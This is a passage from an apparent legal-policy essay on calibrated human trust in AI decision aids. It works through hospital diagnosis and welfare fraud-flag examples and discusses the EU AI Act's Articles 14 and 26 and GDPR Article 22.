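The doctor and DocBot agree about 74 patients, and 72 of those diagnoses (about 97%) are right. When they disagree, DocBot is right 69% of the time. Comparing their diagnoses therefore shows the hospital which 26 patients need another test, which neither diagnosis could show alone. The benefit depends on the doctor making her own diagnosis before she sees DocBot's, and it would be smaller if the two tended to make the same mistakes, as they probably would with an unusual illness.

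Patients can't see whether any of this happens, so their trust would be better founded if the hospital published the results and someone independent checked them. Such checking is close to institutionalised distrust. A hospital that wanted calibrated trust would also have to accept that bad results would lower it.

### Trust in the text of the law

The AI Act gives this reading some support. Its first recital, which In-Mind quotes, lists "promoting the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the Act's aims. Lawmakers who simply distrusted AI would be unlikely to want more people to use it. Oversight that merely reassures people could also increase uptake, but the word "trustworthy" suggests that lawmakers wanted the systems to deserve their users' trust.

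To develop calibrated trust, an overseer needs several of the abilities that Article 14 requires providers to make possible, such as interpreting the output correctly. But the article doesn't mention trust. In-Mind criticises the Act for focusing almost entirely on reducing risk and neglecting other roles of human oversight that could give people reasons to trust AI.

The Act also leaves out much of what the caseworker needs in order to learn. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and, where relevant, to inform the provider, which could help the provider improve the fraud software. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to tell the caseworker which of her decisions were right, or to give her practice without the software.

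Data protection law fits the reading less well. Suppose the caseworker has learned from a thousand properly investigated files that the software's flags for duplicate claims are almost always right. She now confirms them after a glance and spends the time she saves on people who have lost their jobs. Her trust is well calibrated, and claimants as a group are probably better off. But her glance may not count as meaningful involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR, because she relies mainly on the software's record when she accepts those flags. The agency might then need a law authorising automated decisions before it could let her rely on the flags in this way.
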